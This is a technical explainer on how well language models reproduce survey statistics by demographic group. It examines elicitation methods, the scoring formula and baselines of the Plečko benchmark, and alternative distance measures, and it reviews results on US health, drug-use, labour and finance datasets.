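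The weakness of this method is that the stated uncertainty may be no better founded than the estimate. A researcher cannot test this with a single survey figure, but can check over many questions whether the models' 90% intervals contain the survey's figure about 90% of the time, or whether the priors improve estimates made from small samples. The probabilities that likelihood prompting gives for its 22 options could also be read as a prior, but the standard procedure keeps only the most probable option.

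### Why the methods disagree

The methods partly measure different things. A model trained to give the best answer about one 16-year-old should put most of its probability on "no", while a written percentage describes the group. A model can also learn to reproduce a percentage published in text about surveys without its "yes" and "no" probabilities changing to match.

Evidence on temperature supports this explanation for some models. When Meister and colleagues adjusted the temperature of GPT-4's next-token probabilities, its average gap fell from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as the gap for its strings of 30 answers. GPT-4's probabilities therefore contained useful information about the groups but were badly scaled. The same adjustment reduced GPT-3.5's gap from 0.455 to 0.296 but Llama 3's only from 0.495 to 0.469, so overconfidence was not Llama 3's main problem.

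The largest disagreement seems to be between the distribution a model states and the one obtained by sampling its answers, however the sampling is done. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared next-token probabilities with repeated answers on World Values Survey questions and found that they matched closely. This is expected when the answer is a single letter, since sampling draws from those same probabilities. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found that Llama 3.3 70B's repeated choices of a destination had little in common with the distribution it wrote out. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 barely narrowed the difference.

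Newer models' accuracy also depends on the method. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models both ways on economic games and an online personality test. For the personality questions, the models answered as individual people with given demographics, then wrote a distribution of answers for the whole population. Claude Opus 5's simulated answers were off by an average of 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and its written distributions by 0.36. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, showed the reverse, with errors of 0.43 for simulated answers and 0.78 for written distributions. Its training apparently improved its simulations but made its written distributions less accurate.

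Written distributions were not always better for general models either. GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it predicted each player's next move in a repeated game than when it described the whole population's moves at once. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the prompts for individual predictions included the player's earlier moves.

A single score therefore describes a model together with a method. Across the 17 models in *BehaviorBench*, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51 (1 would mean the same order), and Centaur-70B came second in one and last in the other. A poor score from next-token probabilities is weak evidence that a model lacks the statistic, and a good score for written percentages is a poor guide to how its synthetic respondents would answer. Da Silva and colleagues say that the apparent size of the differences between demographic groups also depends partly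 on the method, and they advise comparing models on this only when the method is the same.

### What recent studies use

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved towards using stated distributions for instruction-tuned models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, chose stated distributions to test models including GPT-5, because next-token probabilities are badly calibrated and not every model provides them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* averages three written distributions per question, which smooths out some of the variation between replies.

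*SimBench* (Hu and colleagues) asks tuned models to write out percentages, which was consistently more accurate for them than next-token probabilities, and uses next-token probabilities for base models. The method suits each kind of model, but any comparison between base and tuned models is then partly a comparison of methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by giving all four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, both a prompt for a single answer and a prompt for a distribution.

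For researchers who need synthetic respondents, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write down the distribution and drawing the answers from it with an ordinary random-number generator. The sample's proportions then match that distribution, apart from sampling error. But if the generator draws each person's marijuana use and cigarette use separately, the two will be unrelated in the synthetic sample even if they are correlated in the real population. To preserve the correlation, the researcher has to ask the model for the share of cigarette smokers among marijuana users and among non-users, and each added variable multiplies the number of requests.

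## How a model's distribution is scored against the survey

The benchmark of Plečko and colleagues turns the differences between the model's figures and the survey's into a score. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 means they are no better than those of a rule that uses almost no information about the population. The same answer to the same question can score 50 or 87.5, depending on which rule is used. The worked examples below use invented figures, not benchmark results.

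### The distance between model and survey

The benchmark has 169 tasks, each pairing an outcome with one or more characteristics. Of these, 75 use a single characteristic, as in marijuana use by age. The other 94 combine two to five, as in diabetes by age, sex and income, and all have yes-or-no outcomes.

For each group in a task, Plečko and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the survey and the model over all the possible answers. They then average these sums across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the population:

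D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y | x) − M(y | x)|

The group is x, the answer is y, the survey's distribution is P and the model's is M. The score is a weighted L1 distance that ranges from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 5 percentage points counts once under "yes" and once under "no", so the distance is 0.10.

Suppose a model is asked about the invented town of earlier sections and answers 25% for teenagers and 45% for adults:

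| | Share of town | True share of users | Model's answer | Sum of differences | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 to 17 | 0.10 | 15% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Aged 18 or over | 0.90 | 50% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | | 0.11 |

The adults account for most of the distance, even though the error for teenagers is twice as large, because a large error for a small group adds little to the total.

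### Where the scale starts

A distance of 0.11 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Plečko and colleagues use two baselines. The uniform baseline gives every answer an equal chance, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question. The 0/1 baseline gives every group 0% if the share in the whole population is below half, and 100% if it is above. Whichever baseline is closer to the survey sets the zero:

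S = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / min(D(uniform), D(0/1)), 0)

In the town, the uniform baseline answers 50% for everyone, which is exactly right for adults and 35 points off for teenagers, so its distance is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. The 0/1 baseline answers 0% for everyone and has a distance of 0.93. The smaller distance, 0.07, is the point at which a model scores 0, so the model with a distance of 0.11 also scores 0. That model was within 10 points for both groups and correctly put teenagers below adults, but the uniform baseline was closer overall because adults make up nine tenths of the town. A model that was only 2 points off for each group would score 43. Real marijuana questions could be similarly hard to score well on, since about half of US adults have used the drug.

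*SimBench*, by Hu and colleagues, also measures improvement over a uniform baseline, but it divides the model's error on each question by the baseline's average error across the whole dataset. Dividing by the baseline's error on that question alone would mean dividing by zero whenever people split evenly. Using the average also ensures that an error of a given size lowers the score by the same amount on every question in a dataset.

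On a yes-or-no question about a single group, the 0/1 baseline is closer than the uniform one whenever the true share is below 25% or above 75%. Many illnesses and most kinds of drug use fall in the lower range. If the true share is 10% and the model answers 15%, it is 5 points off. The 0/1 baseline is 10 points off, so the score is 100 × (1 − 5/10) = 50. The uniform baseline is 40 points off, which would give 100 × (1 − 5/40) = 87.5. The gap widens for rarer outcomes:

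| True share | Model's answer | Score against 0/1 baseline | Score against uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 50 | 87.5 |
| 2% | 4% | 0 | 95.8 |
| 2% | 1% | 50 | 97.9 |
| 2% | 10% | 0 | 83.3 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0 | 96.9 |

Against the uniform baseline, a model can estimate a 2% risk at 10%, five times too high, and still score 83, which is the reason for adding the 0/1 baseline. For outcomes below 25%, this stricter baseline makes the score a measure of relative error, so an estimate of half the true share scores 50 and an estimate of double scores 0. A model that tends to understate rare risks will therefore outscore one that overstates them by the same factor.

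In the last row of the table, a model answers correctly and still scores 0. The true share is 1%, and the model chooses the correct range, 0–5%. In likelihood prompting, the researchers record that answer as 2.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points off, while the 0/1 baseline is only 1 point off. The option "exactly 0%" matches the baseline and also scores 0. For any true share below 1.25%, none of the method's 22 options can score above 0. A task's score pools its groups, so the problem is worst where nearly every group has a very low rate, as may happen with heroin use.

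Plečko and colleagues don't make clear which yes-or-no tasks the stricter rule covers. They introduce the 0/1 baseline for tasks with several characteristics, but when they describe the scoring, they say only that it applies to binary outcomes. That would include heroin use by age, which has one characteristic. The score on such a task could be near 0 or near 100, depending on whether the rule applies.

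Questions with more than two answers have only the uniform baseline, which can be very easy to beat. Suppose the workers in an occupation belong to four racial groups, with shares of 75%, 12%, 7% and 6%. The uniform baseline gives each group 25% and has a distance of 1.00. A model that puts everyone in the largest group has a distance of 0.50, so it scores 50 for identifying only the largest group. On a yes-or-no question, a model that put everyone in the larger group would score 0.

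The formula also replaces negative results with 0, which raises averages. A model with results of 40 on one task and −100 on another would average −30, but with the replacement it averages 20. Plečko and colleagues take scores above zero as evidence that the models are closer to the truth than uniform guessing. An average above zero is weaker evidence, because one positive score is enough to produce it.

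### What earns a perfect score

A survey is only a sample, so even a model that matched the population exactly would differ slightly from the survey. Plečko and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a sample's results vary by chance. They draw a new sample of the same size from the survey's own respondents, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the shares and measure how far they are from the originals. After many repetitions, they find the distance that only 5% of the new samples exceed. A model within that distance scores 100, because its answers do not differ significantly from the survey's at the 5% level.

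The printed formula leaves this step out. It gives 100 only when the distance is exactly 0, and an earlier technical report by Plečko and colleagues, from May 2025, has the same formula. If D₀ is the distance of the closer baseline and D₁₀₀ is the bootstrap threshold, the procedure in their text corresponds to

S = 100 × (D₀ − D(model)) / (D₀ − D₁₀₀),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 100 counted as 100.

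The difference between the two versions depends on survey size. In a group of 60 people, 6 of whom have diabetes, the bootstrap threshold is about 7 percentage points, so any answer between roughly 3% and 17% scores 100 by the text. An answer of 15% is in that range, but it scores 50 by the printed formula. With 10,000 people and the same 10% share, the threshold is about 0.6 points, and an answer of 15% scores 53 by the text.

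A small survey therefore makes a perfect score easier to reach. Clustering could make it harder, because a bootstrap that draws respondents one by one ignores clustering and would set the threshold too low. Some answers that are compatible with the survey would then miss a perfect score. This kind of bootstrap also doesn't correct for people who refused to take part or hid their drug use, because every new sample comes from the same set of answers.

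### Fitting the truth for several characteristics

For tasks with one characteristic, Plečko and colleagues take the true share to be the weighted share of each group who gave each answer. This method becomes unreliable when the groups are small. Adding eight income bands to the 400 combinations of age, sex, race and education in the earlier example gives 3,200 groups. A survey of 70,000 people would have an average of about 22 in each, and far fewer in some.

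In a group of 22 people, a single respondent moves the share by 4.5 percentage points. If the true rate of an illness were 2% everywhere, about 64% of such groups would contain no cases, and the direct count would put their risk at 0%. Scoring against these counts would penalise an accurate model. If the true rate were 10% in every group and a model gave exactly that, the counts would still differ from its answers by 5.1 points on average, and it would score only about 49 by the printed formula.

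For these tasks, the researchers instead estimate the shares with LightGBM, a program that fits boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits the respondents by simple conditions, such as whether they are over 50, and predicts a share for each resulting group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. People who differ in only one characteristic fall on the same side of many splits, so the estimate for a small group can draw on data from similar groups, such as women of the same age and education in the next income band.

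Such a flexible model could also fit chance patterns in the sample. To guard against this, the researchers use cross-validation. They divide the respondents into parts, say five, fit the trees on four of them and predict the fifth, then repeat until they have predicted every part. Each respondent's prediction therefore comes from trees fitted without that respondent's answer.

The drawback is that the "correct answer" is now itself a prediction. If a small group has an unusually high rate of diabetes and the trees smooth away most of the difference, a language model that gives the real rate will score worse than one that smooths in the same way. Comparing the fitted shares with direct counts from the larger groups, which are reliable enough for this purpose, could show how serious the problem is.

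### Scoring well without knowing group differences

Both baselines assume almost complete ignorance. A stronger rule, the mean baseline, gives every group the true average for the whole population. Consider two groups of equal size, with true shares of 5% and 15%, and five sets of answers:

| Answers for the two groups | What is right about them | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% (mean baseline) | The population average | 5 points | 50 |
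| 10% and 20% | The difference of 10 points | 5 points | 50 |
| 2.5% and 7.5% | The ratio of 1 to 3 | 5 points | 50 |
| 15% and 5% | The population average | 10 points | 0 |
| 5% and 15% | Everything | 0 points | 100 |

The 0/1 baseline gives 0% for both groups and is off by 10 points on average, so an average error of 5 points scores 50. The mean baseline gets this score without any information about how the groups differ. The second set of answers gets the same score with exactly the right difference between the groups but the wrong level. This set would be much more useful to a user who wants to know whether one group is at higher risk.

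The mean baseline scores higher when the groups are more alike. If the true shares were 9% and 11%, it would score 90. So a high score is informative about group differences only on tasks where the groups differ substantially.

Plečko and colleagues discuss the mean baseline in an appendix, where it averages 46 points, and they say there is an argument for including it in future versions of the benchmark. If this baseline were used as the zero point, the three answers above that score 50 would all drop to 0, including the one with the correct difference. It is also a demanding standard, because it uses the true average from the survey, while a language model has to supply its own. The baseline is more useful as a separate comparison than as a new zero, because readers can then see both whether a model has the level roughly right and whether it adds any information about the groups.

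### What other measures would show

Plečko and colleagues chose the L1 distance over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure defined as Σ P log(P / M). Gibbs and Su (2002) explain in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* that this divergence becomes infinite if M gives zero probability to an outcome that has a positive probability under P. If a model answered 0% for a drug that 0.4% of a group had used, the divergence would be infinite, but the L1 distance would be only 0.008.

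Other studies use still other measures, and these can disagree about which model is best. Suppose a survey asks how often people drink alcohol, and three models estimate the answers:

| | Never | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 9% | 11% |
| Model C | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Four measures give these errors, with 0 as a perfect match in each column:

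| | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Earth mover's distance | Error in share who drink daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0 points |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 10 points |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.100 | 0 points |

Model B ties for best in the first column and is the worst in the last.

Meister and colleagues reported total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Using it instead of L1 would not change the benchmark's scores, because the factor of two cancels when one distance is divided by another. Models A and B would each score 78 and Model C 33. Total variation distance does not account for how far apart the answers are. Model A turns some abstainers into monthly drinkers and Model B turns the same number into daily drinkers, but both get the same score. This affects the benchmark's education and salary tasks,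 where confusing neighbouring levels lowers the score as much as confusing the top with the bottom.

Earth mover's distance takes the order of the answers into account. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of people moved times the number of steps they move. da Silva and colleagues calculate it by adding up the absolute differences between the cumulative shares at each step of the scale and dividing by the number of steps. For Model A the cumulative differences are 0.10, 0 and 0, which gives 0.10 / 3 = 0.033. For Model B they are 0.10 at all three steps, which gives 0.10. Model C also gets 0.10, because moving 30% of people one step takes as much work as moving 10% of them three steps. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that is slightly wrong about many people from one that is very wrong about a few. It also treats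 all steps as equal, although the step from weekly to daily drinking may matter more to a doctor than the step from never to monthly.

Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the Kullback–Leibler formula to compare each distribution with the midpoint between the two, then averages the results. The midpoint has some probability wherever either distribution does, so the value is never infinite. The order of the answers does not affect the score. Model B does worse than Model A because daily drinking is rare in the survey and Model B's share for it is eleven times the survey's, not because "daily" is far from "never".

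This measure mostly hides how large an error is in percentage points. If the true share on a yes-or-no question is 10%, an answer of 15% gives a divergence of 0.004 and an answer of 30% gives 0.047. Quadrupling the error multiplies the divergence by about eleven, yet 0.047 still looks close to a perfect 0. An answer of 0% gives 0.052, slightly worse than 30%, although it is off by 10 points instead of 20. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare generated health records with the BRFSS survey, and reported an average divergence of 0.054 for diabetes. The error in percentage points could be far from 5.

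Comparing such values across studies can also mislead. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance when calculated with base-2 logarithms, which Anderson and colleagues use. A study that reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence will therefore tend to show smaller numbers for the same errors than one that reports the total variation distance.

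Absolute error in percentage points is the easiest measure to understand. On a yes-or-no question it equals both the total variation distance and the earth mover's distance, multiplied by 100. It doesn't show how large an error is relative to the true share. An estimate of 6% for a true share of 1% scores the same as an estimate of 55% for a true share of 50%, although the first is six times the true share. When a question has more than two answers, researchers often report the error for just one of them, which leaves out errors on the rest. Models A and C both match the survey exactly on daily drinking, but Model C is 30 points off on the share who never drink.

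If researchers apply any of these measures only to the whole population, errors about individual groups can cancel out. Da Silva and colleagues construct three imaginary models that all match a survey's overall distribution exactly. One gives every group the same distribution of answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third assigns differences of the right size to the wrong groups.

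## Results across ten US datasets

All 169 tasks in the benchmark of Plečko and colleagues ask about groups, so errors that cancel out across the whole population can't raise a model's score. The best average score was 41 out of 100 on tasks where one characteristic defines the groups and 33 on tasks where several do. On the latter, no model beat the mean baseline, which gives every group the true population average.

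### The tasks

The 75 tasks with one characteristic cover all ten datasets, and the 94 with two to five characteristics cover four of them. Some datasets supply far more tasks than others:

| Dataset | One characteristic | Two to five | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Finances | 15 | 11 | Food spending, home ownership, assets, debt, net worth |
| American Community Survey | 12 | – | Employment status, employer, salary, education |
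| NSDUH | 10 | 33 | Alcohol, cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine, heroin |
| MEPS | 10 | 11 | Health spending, medical and dental visits, insurance |
| General Social Survey | 10 | – | Political views, party |
| BRFSS | 9 | 39 | Diabetes, blood pressure, depression, exercise and other health questions |
| NHANES | 4 | – | Diabetes, body mass index, weekly drinking |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2 | – | Sex and race of workers by occupation |
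| FBI arrest statistics | 2 | – | Sex and race by type of crime |
| IPEDS | 1 | – | Sex of graduates by type of degree |
| Total | 75 | 94 | |

The tasks with several characteristics cover only eight outcomes: diabetes, high blood pressure and depression (13 tasks each), and health insurance, recent smoking, marijuana use, cocaine use and home ownership (11 each). Tasks on the same outcome differ only in how they combine age, sex, race, education and, for the three BRFSS outcomes, income.

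None of the 169 tasks tests a marginal distribution, such as the share of all adults with diabetes, so a low score doesn't show whether a model has the wrong overall rate or the wrong differences between groups. The benchmark also doesn't test the question about the tired 45-year-old woman from the first section, because its tasks cover diabetes by body mass index and diabetes by age and sex, but not diabetes by all three together.

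### The models

Plečko and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ten are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B (2023), DeepSeek 7B (2024), Llama 3 8B and 70B (2024) and Gemma 3 27B (2025). The others are Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), which has no public base version, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 (2025). They also tested two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (both 2025), on some of the tasks. R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

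### Average scores

The best averages among the open models came from instruction-tuned versions:

| | Question-answer prompting | Likelihood prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 75 tasks with one characteristic | 22 | 41 |
| 94 tasks with two to five | 17 | 33 |

These scores are easier to interpret in percentage points. Suppose 10% of people have an illness. The 0/1 baseline, which answers 0% for every group, is then off by 10 points on average and scores 0. By the printed formula, a score of 17 means an average error of 8.3 points, 33 means 6.7 points and 41 means 5.9 points. A model with an average error of 6.7 points on a 10% risk is not much use to a patient, though its estimates do indicate that the illness is uncommon.

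The prompting method made more difference than the choice of model. In their technical report of May 2025, Plečko and colleagues gave these averages for the 94 tasks:

| Model | Question-answer prompting | Likelihood prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 17 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 27 |

Llama 3 70B was the weakest of the three under question-answer prompting, but with likelihood prompting, which asks for a probability directly, it scored higher than any open model did with question-answer prompting. Llama 3 8B did worse with likelihood prompting. A small model may be unable to handle a list of 22 probability ranges, regardless of what it has learned about the population.

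The best average on the one-characteristic tasks was 28 with question-answer prompting in the May version and 22 in the November version. Both versions use the same 75 tasks, so the drop presumably comes from a change in how the researchers ran or scored the models. A difference of five or six points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one encodes more knowledge than the other.

### GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the mean baseline

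Plečko and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 63 of the 94 tasks, all with likelihood prompting. They excluded tasks that needed more than 250 queries, which ruled out every task with four or five characteristics and left 40 with two and 23 with three.

Both models outscored the open models on these tasks. Plečko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have done well because it is probably the largest model they tested, although OpenAI has not published its size. There is little support for this explanation in the open models' results, since Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored higher with both methods than Llama 3 with 70 billion.

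Neither OpenAI model reached the mean baseline, which averages 46. The May report gives this average for all 94 tasks, and the November version gives it alongside the results for the 63 tasks.

The groups differed considerably, even though the mean baseline scored 46. For an illness that 10% of people have, that score corresponds to an average error of 5.4 percentage points, so a typical group's rate would be about 15% or 5%. The baseline still did better than every model, though it had the advantage of taking the population average from the survey.

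Plečko and colleagues say that using the mean baseline as the zero point would put all the models' scores close to 0. Whether it would depends on how often a model beats the baseline on individual tasks, because the formula gives a task 0 when the model does worse than the baseline but keeps the positive score when it does better.

Later work on a different benchmark suggests that such wins are rare. Da Silva and colleagues, whose 2026 tests included much newer models, used a similar baseline that gives every group the average of the groups' survey answers. The models were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations. In 134 of the 164, however, they scored above 0 on a separate measure of how well the differences between groups match the survey's. The baseline scores 0 on that measure, so a model can be less accurate than the baseline and still capture some of the differences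 between groups.

### Health

Three health surveys supply 73 of the 169 tasks, more than any other subject. These tasks include diabetes by state, dental visits by race, and high blood pressure by age, sex and income. None of the three surveys was among the four datasets on which models did best in the one-characteristic tasks.

All nine BRFSS tasks with one characteristic compare states. If two states of equal size have diabetes rates of 8% and 14%, the 0/1 baseline is off by 11 points on average. A model that chooses the range 10–15% for both is recorded as answering 12.5% and is off by 3 points on average, so it scores 73 without distinguishing the states. If it chooses 15–20% for both, it scores 41. A low score on such a task therefore mainly reflects a wrong national level rather than errors in the differences between states. When Anderson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro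 (2025) generate survey records for Colorado and Mississippi, the models came fairly close on exercise, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.009.

Even GPT-4.1 had difficulty with health insurance. Plečko and colleagues list 11 tasks on which it scored 0, including insurance by education and sex and insurance by education and race. Because most people are insured, a small error can result in a score of 0. If 92% of every group had insurance, for example, the 0/1 baseline would answer 100% and be 8 points off. An answer of 80–85% would be 9.5 points off and score 0, while the correct range, 90–95%, would score 94.

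If the list of 11 is complete, GPT-4.1 scored above 0 on all 22 of its tasks about diabetes, blood pressure and depression. These outcomes vary a good deal with age and income, and they leave more room to improve on the baselines than insurance does.

### Alcohol, tobacco and drugs

The survey on drug use produced some of the worst results. With likelihood prompting, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored exactly 0 on all 33 smoking, marijuana and cocaine tasks that involved several characteristics. Mistral 7B scored above 0 on some of the corresponding health tasks.

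GPT-4.1 had trouble mainly with marijuana use, which accounts for eight of its 11 listed scores of zero. It was tested on nine marijuana tasks, and the only one not listed as a zero is marijuana use by age, sex and race. Smoking by education, sex and race is also listed as a zero.

Part of the reason is that about half of adults have used marijuana, so the uniform baseline of 50% is hard to beat. For a group at the adult average of 51.0%, the baseline is off by 1 point. The correct range in likelihood prompting is 50–55%, which the researchers record as 52.5%, so a model that picks it is off by 1.5 points. Picking the correct range is less accurate than the baseline whenever the true share is within 1.25 points of 50%. A score of zero on marijuana use by sex and race may therefore be a poor measure of GPT-4.1's knowledge.

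The zeros on tasks that include age are harder to excuse, because far fewer teenagers than adults have used marijuana. Suppose that a tenth of the people surveyed are teenagers, that 13.0% of them have used it, and that the rate is 51.0% among adults of every age. The uniform baseline is then off by 0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.6 points on average. Choosing the right range for both groups gives an average error of 1.4 points and a score of 70. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on marijuana use by age and sex, by age and race, and by age and education, so under these assumptions its answers must have been off by at least 4.6 points on average. In reality, use also varies by age among adults, which makes the baseline less accurate and the minimum error larger.

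### Education, occupations and arrests

Models did best on the FBI arrest statistics, the American Community Survey, and the education and labour data. Typical questions concern the sex of a physical sciences graduate or the race of a librarian. The education results come from only four tasks: the sex of graduates by type of degree, and people's level of education by sex, by race and by age. In the tasks with several characteristics, education is used only to help describe a group.

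Plečko and colleagues proposed in May that published tables explained the pattern. The FBI, the Department of Labor and the Department of Education put the relevant figures on their websites, so models may have been trained on the same numbers that the benchmark tests. In November, Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the questions and found none. The models could still have learned the percentages from the tables without having seen the benchmark's wording.

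But publication alone can't be the reason, because SAMHSA also publishes marijuana use by age, and drug use was not among the subjects on which the models were most accurate. How often people repeat a figure may matter more than whether an agency has published it, though Plečko and colleagues did not test this. Journalists and teachers often discuss the share of women among nurses or engineers, but few discuss cocaine use by level of education.

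The scoring rule probably helped too. The share of women varies widely across occupations and degrees, so the baselines are weak. Take two invented occupations of equal size, one with 90% women and the other with 10%. The uniform baseline is off by 40 points and the 0/1 baseline by 50. A model that answers 75% and 25% is off by 15 points and scores 63, but someone who knew only which occupation was mostly female could do as well. The same 15-point average error on an illness that affects 10% of people would score 0.

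The mean baseline would predict 50% for both occupations and score 0. Its average score of 46 comes from the tasks with several characteristics, which don't include occupations, degrees or arrests, so it can't be compared with the results on these subjects. Models may well predict who works in which job better than the population average does.

Questions about race have more than two possible answers, so a model can score 50 just by naming the largest group, as the previous section showed. The arrest, occupation and census tasks all include such questions. A high score on them is easier to get than a high score on questions about a rare illness.

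The ranking of the datasets could also easily change. The FBI, labour and education data together supply only five of the 75 tasks, so one easy task can put a dataset at the top. The census result is more reliable because it draws on twelve tasks, which cover employment status, employer, salary and education. Most of the best-scoring tasks name sex or race, although most models did slightly worse on such tasks across the whole benchmark.

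### Household finance and politics

Twenty-six tasks about money come from the Survey of Consumer Finances. Fifteen cover food spending, home ownership, assets, debt or net worth by age, race or education, and eleven cover home ownership by combinations of characteristics. Ten tasks from the General Social Survey cover political views and party by age, sex, race, education and income. Neither survey was among the four datasets with the best results, although one of those four includes salary questions from the census.

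The way dollar amounts are grouped into answer options can change a model's score. If each option for net worth covers about a quarter of all households, the uniform baseline is already close to the overall distribution, and a model must reproduce differences between groups to beat it. The baseline is much less accurate when the options are round sums and most households fall into one of them, so the same level of accuracy earns a higher score. Scores on assets and salaries are therefore poor evidence of which one a model reproduces better.

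Home ownership was one of the subjects on which GPT-4.1 may have had no zeros, since none of its nine home-ownership tasks is on the list of 11. Older people are much more likely to own a home than young adults, and a model that captures this difference can do better than a flat answer of 50% or 100%.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Plečko and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on the 94 tasks with several characteristics. In every pair, the tuned version's average score was the same as the base version's or slightly higher. On individual tasks, tuning often raised a score from 0 to above 0, and less often lowered one, for example with DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3. Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning isn't important for this kind of knowledge.

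Tuning may change a model's answers more than the scores show. If it moves them from around 50% towards 0 or 100%, as in the income test of Cruz and colleagues, a model that behaves like the uniform baseline could come to behave like the 0/1 baseline. It would score 0 both before and after tuning, so the average would not change.

For a group in which 10% of people have diabetes, the first model would estimate the risk at 50%, which would alarm users needlessly, and the second would estimate it at 0%, which would falsely reassure them. The absolute differences behind the scores would distinguish the models, since the first is off by 40 percentage points and the second by 10.

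### From two characteristics to five

Stone's theorem suggests that distributions should become harder to learn as characteristics are added, but the scores show no clear fall from two characteristics to five. Plečko and colleagues put this down to the small number of tasks at each level. The kind of task changes as well:

| Characteristics | Tasks | Of these, BRFSS health tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 12 |
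| 3 | 32 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Most tasks with two characteristics concern drugs, smoking, insurance or home ownership. Most tasks with four concern diabetes, blood pressure or depression, as do all three tasks with five. If these health questions are easier for models, this shift could cancel out a real fall in accuracy as characteristics are added.

A fairer comparison would follow one outcome while adding one characteristic at a time. The benchmark contains such a series for diabetes, which starts with sex and race, with age, education and income then added in turn. Because the outcome stays the same, a change in the score would have fewer possible causes.

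Even then, a model that knows little about groups might show no fall. Suppose an illness affects 5% of younger people and 15% of older people. Splitting each age group into equal halves by income gives rates of 2% and 8% among the young and 10% and 20% among the old. The 0/1 baseline is off by 10 points on average, whether the task groups people by age alone or by age and income.

| Model | Score by age | Score by age and income |
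|---|---|---|
| Always answers 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Knows the age pattern exactly, ignores income | 100 | 60 |

Adding income does not lower the first model's score, because that model had no information about groups to begin with. The second model's score can fall the most. Models that score below the mean baseline resemble the first more than the second, so their scores should stay flat whether or not Stone's pessimism applies to language models.

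Models scored higher on tasks with one characteristic than on tasks with several. Under likelihood prompting, the best model scored 41 on the former and 33 on the latter. This fits the idea that combinations are harder, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap. The one-characteristic tasks include the occupation, arrest and census questions, which have weaker baselines, and their correct answers come from direct counts instead of a fitted model.

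### Models released since

The newest models with published scores on the benchmark date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced all of them. The ten highest-ranked entries in Epoch AI's *Models*, a database of AI models and their test results, all date from March to September 2026. The benchmark's scores cover GPT-4.1 and open models from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how well a current model knows the same statistics.

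Newer models may do better because they are generally more capable and more of them reason before answering. But models several times the size of Llama 3 8B did only moderately better than it, and the population average still beat GPT-4.1. Researchers could test newer models fairly easily, since Plečko and colleagues have published their code and tasks, and each open model took less than an hour to run on their computers.

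The closest tests of recent models use other questions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 as synthetic respondents on a Pew survey about economic inequality. The results would not apply to questions about diabetes or cocaine use, where the answers depend on what people have or do rather than what they think.

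## Estimates for combinations that no published table reports

A model can state the share of women among US nurses by repeating a figure from its training text. It probably can't do that for the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol, because few if any publications report it. The model has to infer the answer from related facts, such as the difference in average weight between people with and without diabetes.

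Choosing the conditions at random makes recall unlikely, because there are far more combinations than published tables. A survey with 30 yes-or-no characteristics has 4,060 sets of three, each with 8 combinations of answers, for a total of 32,480 groups. In the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues, the tasks that combine several characteristics use only age, sex, race, education and income, which agencies often use in their own tables.

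Even a model with the right facts can combine them wrongly. Suppose adults with diabetes weigh 10 kg more than average, and adults with high blood pressure weigh 8 kg more. Many people have both conditions, so each figure already includes part of the other, and people with both might weigh only 13 kg more than average. A model that added the two figures would estimate 18 kg.

### The OpenEstimate benchmark

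Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, built a benchmark of 178 statistics. Of these, 74 come from the 2017–2018 NHANES, 61 from PitchBook, a database of company finances, and 43 from job advertisements on Glassdoor. The procedure is the same for all three:

1. Choose up to three characteristics at random and keep only the matching people, companies or advertisements.
2. Discard the group if it is too small.
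3. Calculate the group's average for some variable, such as weight.
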